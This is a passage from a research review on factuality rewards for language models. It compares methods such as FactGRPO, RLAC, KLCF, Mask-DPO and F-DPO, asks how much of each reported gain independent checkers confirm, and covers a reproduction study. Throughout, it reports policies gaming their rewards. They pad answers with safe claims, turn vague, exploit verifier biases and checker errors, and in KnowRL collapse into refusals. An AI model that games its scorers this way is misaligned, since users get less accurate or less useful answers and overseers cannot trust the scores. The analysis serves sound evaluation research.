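Making the reward binary isn't enough. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried giving 1 to any answer whose VeriScore was above 0.5, and quality still suffered. Padding can push an answer over such a threshold. When the reward was the share of claims that nothing contradicted, the policy went back to adding correct but less relevant statements. When the verifier rated answers from 0 to 10, the policy exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles.

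Another weakness is that an invented detail earns full reward if no retrieved page contradicts it. Most unsupported claims in VeriScore's validation data were uncontradicted in this way. Such claims still became much rarer after training, possibly because a policy can't predict which of its inventions a web page will contradict and so learns to avoid uncertain details in general. The effect may be weaker for subjects with little web coverage, especially since the team discarded training questions with fewer than three usable pages.

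The evaluation used a different scorer from the binary reward. GPT-4.1 extracted the claims, and GPT-4.1-mini checked whether each one was supported, not merely uncontradicted. This gave the VeriScore baseline an advantage, because its reward used the same extraction and verification prompts as the evaluation. The binary reward still scored higher, which makes the result more credible. The comparison is less informative about FactGRPO's main model, since Chen, Asai and colleagues describe no relevance term in their VeriScore reward.

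*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also rewards only answers that are correct throughout, but avoids checking every claim. A second model, the critic, reads the policy's answer and picks one claim that it predicts is false. FActScore checks only that claim. If the claim fails the check, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. Both models then train on the outcome with DPO over many rounds, so the critic keeps adapting to the policy's current mistakes. Padding an answer with safe statements doesn't help the policy, because a good critic will still pick the doubtful claim.

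RLAC raised Qwen3-8B's FActScore from 0.653 to 0.889 on eight-sentence biographies of 50 test subjects. Correct claims per biography rose from 22.5 to 24.3, and incorrect ones fell from 12.0 to 3.0. FactTune-FS, which checks every claim, reached 0.867 in the same setup, so RLAC's main advantage is that it needed fewer checks during training (77,000 compared with 439,000).

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with a critic that didn't learn. Here too, the higher score came with fewer correct claims. This critic gave a slightly higher FActScore than the learning critic (0.825 against 0.817), but the number of correct claims fell from 19.6 before training to 17.8, while the learning critic raised it to 21.6.

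RLAC's instructions fix the number of sentences, so its experiments don't show whether the reward would prevent omission without that limit. The limit also doesn't prevent vagueness. Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies averaged about 34 claims before training and 27 afterwards. The policy may have dropped false details, or replaced some of them with wording too vague for the critic to challenge.

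FActScore also supplied both the training verdicts and the reported result. If it accepts a false claim, the critic earns no reward for flagging it and learns to flag other claims instead. The critic therefore gets better at finding claims that FActScore rejects, which are not quite the same as false claims.

### Rewards that list what an answer should contain

Unlike these two designs, *From Refuse to Richness* rewards an answer for including what the reader needs. It uses a rubric, a list of points that a good answer to a particular question should cover. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each draft a list, and a third model merges the two into at most 25 required and optional points. The coverage score is 0.8 times the share of required points that the answer covers. If the answer covers them all, optional points can add up to 0.2 more. With eight required points and four optional ones, an answer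 that covers six required points scores 0.6, and one that covers all eight plus two optional points scores 0.9.

The paper's preferred reward combines three parts:

reward = 0.5 · G + 0.4 · coverage + 0.1 · J

G is 1 if every factual sentence in the answer is supported and 0 otherwise, and J again records whether a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's. The experiments compared this reward with simpler ones on two models. One comparison reward uses FactGRPO's terms for detail and relevance but replaces precision with G, which makes it harsher than FactGRPO's own reward.

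| Reward | Qwen3-4B: fully supported | Qwen3-4B: coverage | DeepSeek 8B: fully supported | DeepSeek 8B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 20.6% | 36.4% |
| G only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 51.2% | 16.3% |
| G with FactGRPO's detail and relevance terms | 30.8% | 41.8% | 49.6% | 22.3% |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 14.9% | 52.8% |
| G and coverage | 25.8% | 48.0% | 49.9% | 45.7% |
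| G, coverage and J | 27.3% | 49.9% | 38.2% | 46.1% |

Training on G alone made answers more reliable but less complete. In early runs, the DeepSeek model's answers shrank so quickly that the team added a penalty for very short ones. On that model, FactGRPO's extra terms did little to restore coverage, but adding the rubric nearly tripled coverage compared with G alone and hardly reduced support. On Qwen3-4B, however, the rubric versions improved support by only 4 to 6 points.

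Like the lists of reference facts in other work, the rubric measures whether a response covers the expected points, which recall at K does not, and it gives no credit for filler. Vague answers could still score well, depending on how precisely the rubric states each point and how strictly the judge applies it.

Combining truth and coverage this way creates a new problem, because a false statement about a required point can count as coverage. The judge checks whether an answer covers a point separately from whether its sentences are supported. Once an answer contains one unsupported sentence, G is already 0, so more unsupported sentences carry no further penalty and may raise the coverage score. This would help explain why Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 16 factual sentences to 25 under the preferred reward while support improved so little.

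Biographies written from memory were the clearest failure. About 10% of those Qwen3-4B wrote before training were fully supported, but almost none were after training with any of the rewards. The paper reasonably attributes the low scores to small models' limited knowledge of the people, but it doesn't explain why the scores fell.

The support and coverage scores aren't independent of training, because the same judge prompt was used in training and testing. The creative-writing test is more independent because GPT-4.1 judged it with a different prompt. The preferred reward raised Qwen3-4B's win rate on that test from 20.8% to 29.2%, but the coverage-only model, whose answers had the least support, scored highest at 37.6%. The test therefore supports the claim that rubrics make models more useful, but it provides no evidence about whether their answers are true.

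Rubrics written by the strongest models can ask for facts that a small model has never learned, and a model under pressure to cover them may guess. KLCF avoids this by building its checklist from the model's own knowledge:

1. The untrained model answers each training question, and a program extracts the claims.
2. Qwen2.5-72B checks every claim against a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025.
3. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor facts, become the checklist for that question, with about 11 items on average.
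4. The supported and refuted claims also serve as training data for a truthfulness model, which estimates the probability that a claim is true.

During training, a small model marks each checklist item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Checklist recall is the share of all items marked consistent. Checklist precision is the same share with missing items excluded. The truthfulness score is the average estimated probability that a claim in the answer is true. The preferred mix weights checklist recall and checklist precision at 25% each and truthfulness at 50%. Smaller terms reward general quality and penalise excessive length.

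Varying the weights for Qwen2.5-14B showed what each part contributes. The win rates are against the untrained model.

| Reward | FActScore | Win rate on LongFact | Win rate on Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 46.8% | – | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Preferred mix | 61.2% | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 36.8% | 15.3% |

As with FactGRPO, the highest factuality score came with the lowest win rate, although this time a learned model supplied the reward instead of a public scorer. The win rates above 90% were against a raw model with no instruction training and ten examples in its prompt. A fairer test started from a model that already had instruction training. In that test, KLCF won 79.3% of its LongFact comparisons, and its FActScore rose from 48.7% to 55.7%. Training on FActScore itself had given a slightly higher FActScore, 57.6%, but a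 win rate of 29.6%.

KLCF's checklist therefore closes much of the coverage gap, and it discourages guessing better than a rubric that doesn't account for what the model knows. Padding can still raise the truthfulness score because the score is an average. The checklist and the length penalty discourage padding but don't remove the incentive. The truthfulness model is also about 83% accurate on a balanced test set, and a policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. A checklist drawn from a model's own answers can't include an important fact that was missing from the sampled answers.

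KLCF doesn't use its reported scorers as rewards, but its rewards and factuality evaluations both rely on Qwen2.5-72B. That model labelled the claims behind both parts of the reward, and it also extracted and verified the claims in every factuality evaluation, often against the same copy of Wikipedia. If it accepts a false claim, that claim can enter the checklist, be labelled true in the truthfulness model's training data, and then count as supported in the results. The win rates come from GPT-4.1, so they don't have this problem.

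## How much of the gain do people and different checkers confirm?

Suppose a policy's FActScore rises by 20 points, and people who read the same answers find that accuracy rose by 15. They confirm three quarters of the gain. The confirmed share turns this comparison into a formula:

confirmed share = gain under an independent check / gain under the training scorer

A confirmed share of 1 means the whole gain also appears in the independent check, and 0 means none of it does. In the earlier example, a policy replaced false dates with false remarks that its verifier often missed. Its score rose from 0.64 to 0.80 while the proportion of true claims stayed at six in ten, so the confirmed share is 0. The ratio is meaningful only if both measures are applied to the same answers and use comparable units, and few papers publish enough data to calculate it.

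### People check FactTune

The clearest human check is still Tian and colleagues' 2023 test of the Llama-1 version of FactTune-FS, which was trained on FActScore's rankings. They paid raters on Prolific, an online recruitment platform, about $16 to $18 an hour. Each rater received a question, an answer and the title of a Wikipedia article, then counted the facts in the answer and how many were wrong.

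| Answers | Checked by | Ordinary fine-tuning | FactTune-FS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 |
| Biographies | FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 |
| Medical answers | People | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 |
| Medical answers | FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 |

The confirmed share is 105% for biographies and 65% for medical answers. On biographies, people were 8 or 9 points stricter than FActScore both before and after training, so the difference almost cancels out when the gain is calculated. On medical answers, FActScore was 13 points stricter than people before training and 3 points stricter after. It had been rejecting claims that people accepted, and training made such claims rarer. So about a third of the medical gain may have come from answers that suited FActScore better, for instance by staying closer to what the Wikipedia article covers.

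These percentages depend on how the gain is expressed. People found that training removed 63% of the errors in biographies, compared with 76% as measured by FActScore. For medical answers, the figures were 52% and 58%. Calculated from these reductions, the share of the improvement that people confirm is 83% for biographies and 89% for medical answers, so medical answers now have the higher share. People found a large improvement on both tasks under either calculation.

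The medical answers that people checked also don't seem typical of the full test. FActScore rose by 27.2 points on them, but by 7.7 points in the paper's main results for the same pair of models. The main results include a relevance check, which may explain some of the difference. Multiplying the 7.7 points by 65% is therefore not a valid way to calculate the real gain.

The raters replaced FActScore's claim extractor and verifier but used the same evidence source, so the raters and FActScore could both count a true fact as an error if Wikipedia lacked it. The raters also weren't asked about specificity, so a decade counted as a fact just as an exact date did. The human check is therefore good evidence that FactTune's gain didn't come mainly from exploiting wrong labels, but it provides little evidence about whether the answers became vaguer.

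FactTune also trained on DPO pairs built in advance, so its policy couldn't find shortcuts by trial and error, as a policy can in online reinforcement learning. The confirmed shares of its gain may not hold for online training.

Tian and colleagues also had GPT-4 count the factual errors in each answer. Its average error counts correlated strongly with FActScore's, and it found far fewer errors after training. They plot the results on a separate scale for each dataset, which shows that GPT-4 and FActScore agree on the direction of the change but doesn't show how much of the gain GPT-4 confirms. They conclude that the improvements don't come from exploiting the evaluation protocol. The evidence better fits their narrower claim, made elsewhere, that the models don't suffer from "extreme reward overoptimization".

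### Mask-DPO under two scorers

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, scored the same answers with the program that had labelled their training data and with FActScore. Their method addresses a weakness of ordinary DPO, which makes every sentence in the better answer more likely, including the false ones:

1. Llama-3.1-8B writes 32 answers to each training question.
2. ANAH-v2, a model trained to spot hallucinations, labels every sentence.
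3. The answers with the highest and lowest shares of acceptable sentences form a pair.
4. DPO learns only from the acceptable sentences in the better answer and the hallucinated ones in the worse answer, and ignores the rest.

For comparison, they trained the same model with FactTune, which uses FActScore to build the pairs, and with ordinary DPO on pairs chosen by ANAH-v2. The first two columns of scores cover 177 held-out questions, and the last covers biographies, a task that wasn't in the training data.

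| Llama-3.1-8B | ANAH-v2 | FActScore | FActScore on biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.2 | 19.4 | 30.3 |
| FactTune | 56.8 | 22.7 | 38.0 |
| Ordinary DPO with ANAH-v2 | 68.4 | 23.4 | – |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5 | 25.6 | 39.4 |

Mask-DPO gained 28.3 points on ANAH-v2 and 6.1 on FActScore, a confirmed share of 22%. That share understates the confirmed gain because the two scales differ. ANAH-v2 grades sentences, while FActScore grades smaller claims, and every model in the paper scores low on FActScore for these questions.

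A straight line fitted through the paper's scores for nine untrained models, from four model families, gives about 0.45 points on FActScore for each extra point on ANAH-v2. At that rate, Mask-DPO's 28.3-point gain on ANAH-v2 should have come with about 12.6 points on FActScore, but it gained 6.1, roughly half. FactTune gained 7.6 points on ANAH-v2 and 3.2 on FActScore, close to the 3.4 the line predicts. This estimate is rough because none of the nine models scored above 54 on ANAH-v2, and the line may not hold at Mask-DPO's 77. But it suggests that a good part of Mask-DPO's gain is specific to the scorer it trained on.

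The two middle rows show a similar pattern. Gu and colleagues describe the choice of scorer as the main difference between them, and switching from FActScore to ANAH-v2 for building the pairs added 11.6 points on ANAH-v2 and 0.8 on FActScore. They argue that this rules out reward hacking, because the model trained with ANAH-v2 scored higher on both. Their argument is plausible, since FactTune scored lower even on FActScore, which it had trained on, and ANAH-v2 may simply provide better labels. But the size of the gain still depends heavily on which scorer measures it.

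Sentences with no facts probably didn't cause this, although they can raise the score because ANAH-v2 treats them as acceptable. On the held-out questions, the number of sentences fell by 24% while the number of claims fell by only 10%, so each sentence contained more claims on average.

On biographies, unsupported claims fell from 31.6 to 15.2 per answer, but supported claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. Many readers would accept that trade, but the 9-point rise in FActScore doesn't show the loss of supported claims.

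After finding that the two scorers agreed on the ranking, Gu and colleagues used only ANAH-v2 for most of their later experiments. In one, each model wrote up to 256 answers to a question, and ANAH-v2 picked the best. The trained model scored 94.1 and the untrained one 81.0. They interpret the remaining gap as evidence that training changed the model's internal knowledge. But ANAH-v2 had labelled the training data, chosen the answers and graded them, so the gap could also reflect what it tends to accept. In their limitations section, they acknowledge that using the same scorer for training and evaluation creates a risk of reward hacking that their extra evaluation can't fully remove.

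### F-DPO and the problem with a different benchmark

Chaduvula and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to label F-DPO's training answers and to grade the results. They report two tests with that grader, one on held-out prompts from the same source as the training data and one on AlpacaEval's 805 general instructions. The table gives the hallucination rate before and after F-DPO.

| Model | Held-out prompts | AlpacaEval |
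|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% → 8.4% | 1.7% → 3.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% → 30.0% | 11.0% → 9.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% → 15.4% | 2.0% → 2.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% → 8.2% | 2.0% → 1.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% → 11.6% | 4.4% → 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% → 0.8% | 0.9% → 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% → 6.8% | 2.3% → 1.1% |

Gemma-2-2B got worse on the held-out prompts, although the paper describes consistent improvements across all models. The model improved only relative to standard DPO, which had raised its rate to 14.2%.

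On AlpacaEval, most of the gain disappears even though the grader is the same. Four models improved, three got slightly worse, and no hallucination rate changed by more than 2 points. This is partly because GPT-4o-mini found hardly any hallucinations in most models' answers to begin with, which left little room to improve. Even so, Qwen3-8B's fivefold reduction clearly applies to one kind of prompt and not to requests in general.

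Unlike the previous two tests, the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA replaces the grader with a fixed answer key. When Chaduvula and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-14B, F-DPO raised the model's accuracy at picking the one true answer from 50.0% to 58.5%, while standard DPO lowered it to 47.2%. This is useful evidence that F-DPO taught the model something that doesn't depend on how GPT-4o-mini grades its answers.

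The TruthfulQA result can't show what share of the gain is confirmed. The hallucination rate fell by 6.4 points and TruthfulQA accuracy rose by 8.5 points, but the two figures come from different questions and measure different abilities, so their ratio of 133% is meaningless. To pass the multiple-choice test, a model only has to give a true sentence a higher probability than the false ones beside it. DPO trains almost exactly this skill, by raising the probability of one given text relative to another. A model can get better at this and still invent a date when it has to write the sentence itself.

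The model's scores fell slightly on the version of TruthfulQA where it writes its own answers. For example, ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, fell from 0.315 to 0.306. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute this to more cautious and concise answers. That is plausible, and word overlap is a poor measure of truth, so the drop isn't evidence for or against the gain.

The appendix reports no second judge and no human comparison of models before and after training. It reports training runs of Llama-3.2-1B with three random seeds. Hallucination rates averaged 29.2% with F-DPO and 41.3% with standard DPO, and varied little between runs. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain that model's gain, but GPT-4o-mini graded all the runs.

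The judge's correlation with human annotators also doesn't show whether the judge is biased towards F-DPO's answers. To detect such a bias, people would have to rate answers from both the untrained and the trained model.

### Changing the judge in other recent work

The table lists the cases where a different check allows some comparison. The percentages for TruthRL are hallucination rates on CRAG with retrieved documents. Only the FactTune rows use human judgments.

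| Method | Main scorer | Different check | Confirmed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactTune-FS, biographies | FActScore: 66.9% → 92.1% | Human raters: 58.2% → 84.6% | 105% |
| FactTune-FS, medical answers | FActScore: 53.4% → 80.6% | Human raters: 66.2% → 83.8% | 65% |
| Mask-DPO | ANAH-v2: 49.2 → 77.5 | FActScore: 19.4 → 25.6 | 22%, or about half after adjusting the scale |
| TruthRL | Llama-3.3-70B: 43.5% → 19.4% | Qwen2.5-72B: 45.3% → 20.2% | 104% |
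| TruthRL | Llama-3.3-70B: 43.5% → 19.4% | Gemma-3-27B: 42.9% → 18.2% | 102% |
| F-DPO, Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o-mini: 7.2% → 0.8% | TruthfulQA choices: 50.0% → 58.5% | None, because the task differs |

TruthRL's result barely changed when different models graded the answers. Wei and colleagues used three graders from different developers, and all three found a fall of 24 or 25 points. One reason is that CRAG has short answers, and deciding whether an answer is right, wrong or an abstention leaves much less room for disagreement than checking thirty claims in a biography. The scoring formula, including the value it gives to an abstention, also stayed the same for all three graders.

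A few methods use a different checker for their main result, so there is no gain on the training scorer to compare it with. One example is the binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues. Their introduction says the hallucination rate in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, while their results section says it fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Both are relative reductions of about 40%. On Qwen3-4B, the reduction was 43%, compared with 29% for a VeriScore reward. FactGRPO also used a different verifier and judge for evaluation, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* kept its reward separate from its metrics by design.

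A gain under a different checker is more convincing than one under the training scorer, even without a ratio of the two gains. But a smaller gain than expected doesn't show whether the training scorer made mistakes or the reward was for the wrong thing.

### Separating a bad checker from a bad rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to tell these causes apart. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. Each question has a rubric of weighted criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that a checker marks as met.

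They evaluated the trained models with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, in two ways:

1. The panel grades the same answers against the same rubrics. Any difference from the training reward must come from the checkers.
2. The panel compares answers from the trained and untrained models without seeing the rubric. If judges prefer the trained model with the rubric and the untrained one without it, the rubric is leaving out something they care about.

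These correspond closely to checker errors and metric gaps.

Mahmoud and colleagues track checker errors during training with an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they take the criteria that the training checker has newly marked as met and calculate the share that all three panel members reject. If the policy has just earned credit for 100 equally weighted criteria and all three members reject 65 of them, the rate is 65%.

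| Training checker | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker checker, most of the new credit was eventually undeserved, according to the panel. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by the middle of training and then fell to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising. The model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, likewise rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then lost about a fifth of that gain. With GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, it reached 0.316 by the end of training. The exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points for larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

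Mahmoud and colleagues had also compared the graders with medical and scientific experts on answers from older GPT-4 models. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored 79 to 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. GPT-4o-mini was only slightly worse than the rest on this test, but the difference became much larger once a policy was training against GPT-4o-mini. That is a good reason not to rely on validation that uses ordinary answers. The panel also isn't a gold standard, because GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did.

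*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar but simpler check. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to unfamiliar prompts. The "overclaim fraction" is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger one rejects. The fraction covers all criteria, including any the training judge wrongly credited before training, so it's a less specific measure of what the policy has just learned.

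Outside judges are expensive to run throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't need them. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. This drop should shrink as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. With the weaker checker, the drop stopped shrinking at around the time the panel's score peaked, while the training reward gave no sign that training should stop.

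A better checker didn't solve the second problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a 1-to-7 scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

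Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the rubric weight rewards answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalizes errors or other unwanted content. The policy's answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. They note that their evidence is correlational and that they didn't test the explanation by changing the rubrics.

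The fall in factual correctness doesn't necessarily mean a higher error rate, because the judges were told to base that rating on the number of errors. One or two minor errors earn a 5, and five or more false claims earn a 1. A long answer can therefore get a lower rating than a short one with the same error rate. The judges were also told to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. In the paper's analysis, answers that met more of the criteria that ask for content tended to have more incorrect claims, but not a higher share of incorrect claims, so they might look no worse by precision.

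The results on checker errors probably apply to factuality scorers better than the results on rubrics do. The most common mistake, about a third of more than 53,000 cases, was to accept a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. A claim verifier can make the same mistake when the evidence confirms that someone founded a company but not the year. Other checkers accepted an answer because it was on the right topic, and a verifier reading a page of related facts could do the same. The exploitation rates may not transfer, because Mahmoud and colleagues trained each setup only once and a claim with evidence beside it may be easier to check than a rubric criterion.

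A precision reward is less likely to create a bias towards longer answers with more errors, because it penalises each unsupported claim. The risk is greater with F1@K when K is large, and with rewards that check whether an answer covers a list of points.

The design would work for factuality with few changes. Outside models would label the same extracted claims against the same evidence, and would also compare whole answers without seeing any claim counts. People could do both on a smaller sample, which would also catch mistakes that all the models share.

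## Do the published gains survive an independent reproduction?

A different checker can confirm that a trained model improved, but testing whether the method works for others requires training a model again. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. They first reran each method as closely to its original setup as they could, then applied all five to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and ran the same tests on the results. None of the methods fully reproduced, and none clearly beat the original model on the shared tests.

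### Each method in its own setup

The table compares published results with the reruns. Changes are in points.

| Method and measure | Published | Rerun | Main departure from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography FActScore against standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 | Substitute reward models |
| FLAME, win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% | Substitute reward models, newer judge |
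| FactAlign, released model, F1@100 | +7.3 | +2.7 | Regenerated test questions |
| FactAlign, retrained Gemma-2B, F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.6 | No general preference data |
| FactGRPO, biography precision | +21.2 | +1.1 | About a tenth of the training steps |
| FAITH, accuracy gained from reinforcement learning | +1.2 | +0.3 | About a tenth of the training questions |

**FLAME.** Amatya and colleagues retrained all four of the paper's models at the original size of 70 billion parameters. They count the factuality result as reproduced because FLAME's biographies scored 54.2, above the published 47.9. But all four models scored higher than their published counterparts, so FLAME's lead over standard training is the better comparison, and on biographies it shrank by half. On Alpaca-Fact, the fact-seeking part of AlpacaEval, the lead was 2.5 points instead of 7.1. On FAVA, another set of factual instructions,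 FLAME trailed standard training by 0.6 points, compared with a published lead of 6.

In the rerun, the ordinary fine-tuned model scored 53.9 on biographies before any DPO, only 0.3 points below FLAME. So most of FLAME's 2.6-point lead over standard DPO came from standard DPO making the model less factual, which FLAME mostly avoided. Avoiding that loss is useful, but it's a smaller achievement than making the model more factual.

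Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce the claim that factuality can improve without a loss of helpfulness. They say their substitute reward models may have contributed to the low win rate, but the intermediate models' win rates suggest an earlier cause. After ordinary fine-tuning, the rerun's win rate was close to the one Lin and colleagues published (26.1% against 27.1%). After FLAME's own fine-tuning stage, before any reward model was involved, it was about 10 points lower (19.3% against 29.1%). The rerun had left out some of that stage's training data, so most of the 13.5-point shortfall may come from how the rerun carried out this fine-tuning.

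**FactAlign.** The model that Huang and Chen released gave the strongest positive result in the study. On 190 questions, it scored 2.68 points higher on F1@100 than its starting point, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a confidence interval from 1.28 to 4.15. The gain was 3.13 points with Wikipedia as the evidence source instead of web search. Unsupported claims fell by 19%, from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer, and supported claims rose by 6%.

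The rerun's results are also closer to the original's than the F1 figures suggest. Precision rose by 5.5 points in the rerun, close to the published 6.6. The starting model's answers averaged 46 claims in the rerun, compared with about 122 in the original, so recall at 100 was much lower in the rerun.

Amatya and colleagues' retraining failed, but they left out the general preference data, so they didn't test the full recipe. Huang and Chen had also tried training without that data, and their model lost 0.4 points, which they blamed on overfitting and repetitive text. But in the rerun, the share of answers that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on the general data. This is likely, given both results, but they didn't train a model with that data to check.

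The SimpleQA score of KnowRL's released model reproduced, mainly because the model refused most questions. The released code used a learning rate ten times higher than the paper's. It also passed the model's reasoning to the fact checker without the opening tag, which cut the facts extracted per response from 11.8 to 5.3 and left two fifths of responses with no facts to check. Restoring the tag recovered the factuality signal but didn't stop the policy from collapsing into refusals.

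The **FactGRPO** rerun is the weakest test of the original method. It lasted 400 steps instead of about 3,700 and trained only a small adapter (extra weights added to a frozen model), whereas Chen and colleagues updated the whole model. The average reward was 0.704 in the first 80 steps and 0.718 in the last 80, so the policy had barely begun to learn the rewarded behavior. Before evaluating the model, Amatya and colleagues predicted that the gain would fall far short of the published one.

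The first run also left out the relevance term by mistake. A second run included it and did no better. Biography precision rose by 1.1 points in the first run and fell by 0.9 in the second, which looks like noise around zero.

The shortened reinforcement learning does not explain one discrepancy. In the original paper, supervised fine-tuning alone raised precision by an average of 11 points across six question sets. The rerun used the same 3,000 released examples for that stage, but precision changed by only 0.2 points on biographies and on Alpaca-Fact. The test prompts may be part of the reason, because they contained only the bare question. Every answer during training had the required format, but only 83% of biographies and 60% of Alpaca-Fact answers had it in the tests, so the model may not have been answering the way it was trained to.

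A second outside team, Luo and colleagues, had more success with this kind of reward. They trained models with a VeriScore reward based on FactGRPO, as a baseline for their own method. The table gives average F1@K over five benchmarks.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 |

The reward can raise the score of the model Amatya and colleagues used, at least when VeriScore is also the metric, but it did not raise the scores of the two smaller Qwen models. Teams have little reason to tune a competitor's method carefully, so these figures may underestimate the reward's effect.

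Luo and colleagues also tried the binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues. On Qwen3-8B's biographies, F1@K rose from 39.9 to 40.1. The claim counts in Chen, Asai and colleagues' paper imply a rise of roughly 9 to 16 points for any K between 20 and 32. Luo and colleagues did not reproduce that gain, though differences in training settings could explain why.

### FAITH and the missing refusals

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, address cases where a model has learned a fact but fails to state it. Their method gives the model a written estimate of its own knowledge along with each question:

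1. The model answers every training question six times. The method records how many answers are correct and how much their meanings vary.
2. These two measures sort the question into one of four states. The model "has knowledge" if at least one answer is correct, and is "honest" if all six mean the same thing.
3. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to give the reference answer when the prompt contains the question and its state.
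4. Online reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and adds +2, +1, −1 or −2 depending on the state.
5. A second model reads Wikipedia passages and corrects the answer.

At test time, a separate model predicts the state. The main measure is accuracy on questions the model is judged to know. In the original, the fourth step raised this accuracy by an average of 1.2 points across four question sets. In the rerun, accuracy rose on two of the four sets, and the average gain was 0.3 points. Amatya and colleagues had to skip the fifth step because its training data wasn't available at the time.

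Dong and colleagues also want the model to refuse questions it can't answer, and their second measure credits those refusals. The retrained model almost never refused, although the state predictor classed 17% to 56% of questions as unknown, depending on the question set.

The published reward formula may explain this. The extra points in step 4 depend only on the question's state, which the method fixes before the policy answers. If a question's state is worth −2, a correct answer earns −1, and a wrong answer and a refusal both earn −2. The state therefore changes the total reward but not which answer is best, and refusing never earns more than guessing. The reference answers used in step 3 don't include refusals either.

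### One model and one set of tests

For the common tests, each method trained an adapter of the same size on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o graded the short answers, and VeriScore scored the long ones.

| Model | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: declined | SimpleQA: wrong | TruthfulQA: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 81.2% | 15.4% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 11.7% | 42.4% |
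| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 15.5% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 14.6% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 53.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 17.0% |

FLAME, FactAlign and KnowRL stayed within two points of the untrained model's accuracy on both tests. FactGRPO and FAITH got slightly more SimpleQA questions right, but only by guessing at many more of them. Although both methods are meant to reduce hallucination, FactGRPO's share of wrong answers more than tripled, and FAITH was wrong 95% of the time.

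On long answers, the differences were mostly small. The F1 columns count only claims that a language model judged relevant to the prompt.

| Model | Claims per biography | Biography precision | Biography F1@20, relevant claims | Alpaca-Fact precision | Alpaca-Fact F1@19, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 0.325 | 61.8% | 0.500 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 0.324 | 62.1% | 0.492 |
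| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 0.326 | 59.8% | 0.478 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 0.291 | 58.2% | 0.500 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 0.342 | 62.4% | 0.489 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 0.036 | 10.1% | 0.012 |

Only two improvements were statistically significant. One was in FAITH's precision on biographies after the relevance filter, but this is an artefact of its very short answers, which averaged three words compared with 274 for the untrained model. The other was FactGRPO's 0.017 rise in F1 on biographies. It stopped being significant when Amatya and colleagues raised K from 20 to 23, the median after they added FactGRPO's second run to the pool of models.

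The tests could detect a change of 0.017, so a gain as large as FactGRPO's published one would have been obvious. They can't rule out small gains, or large gains from longer training.

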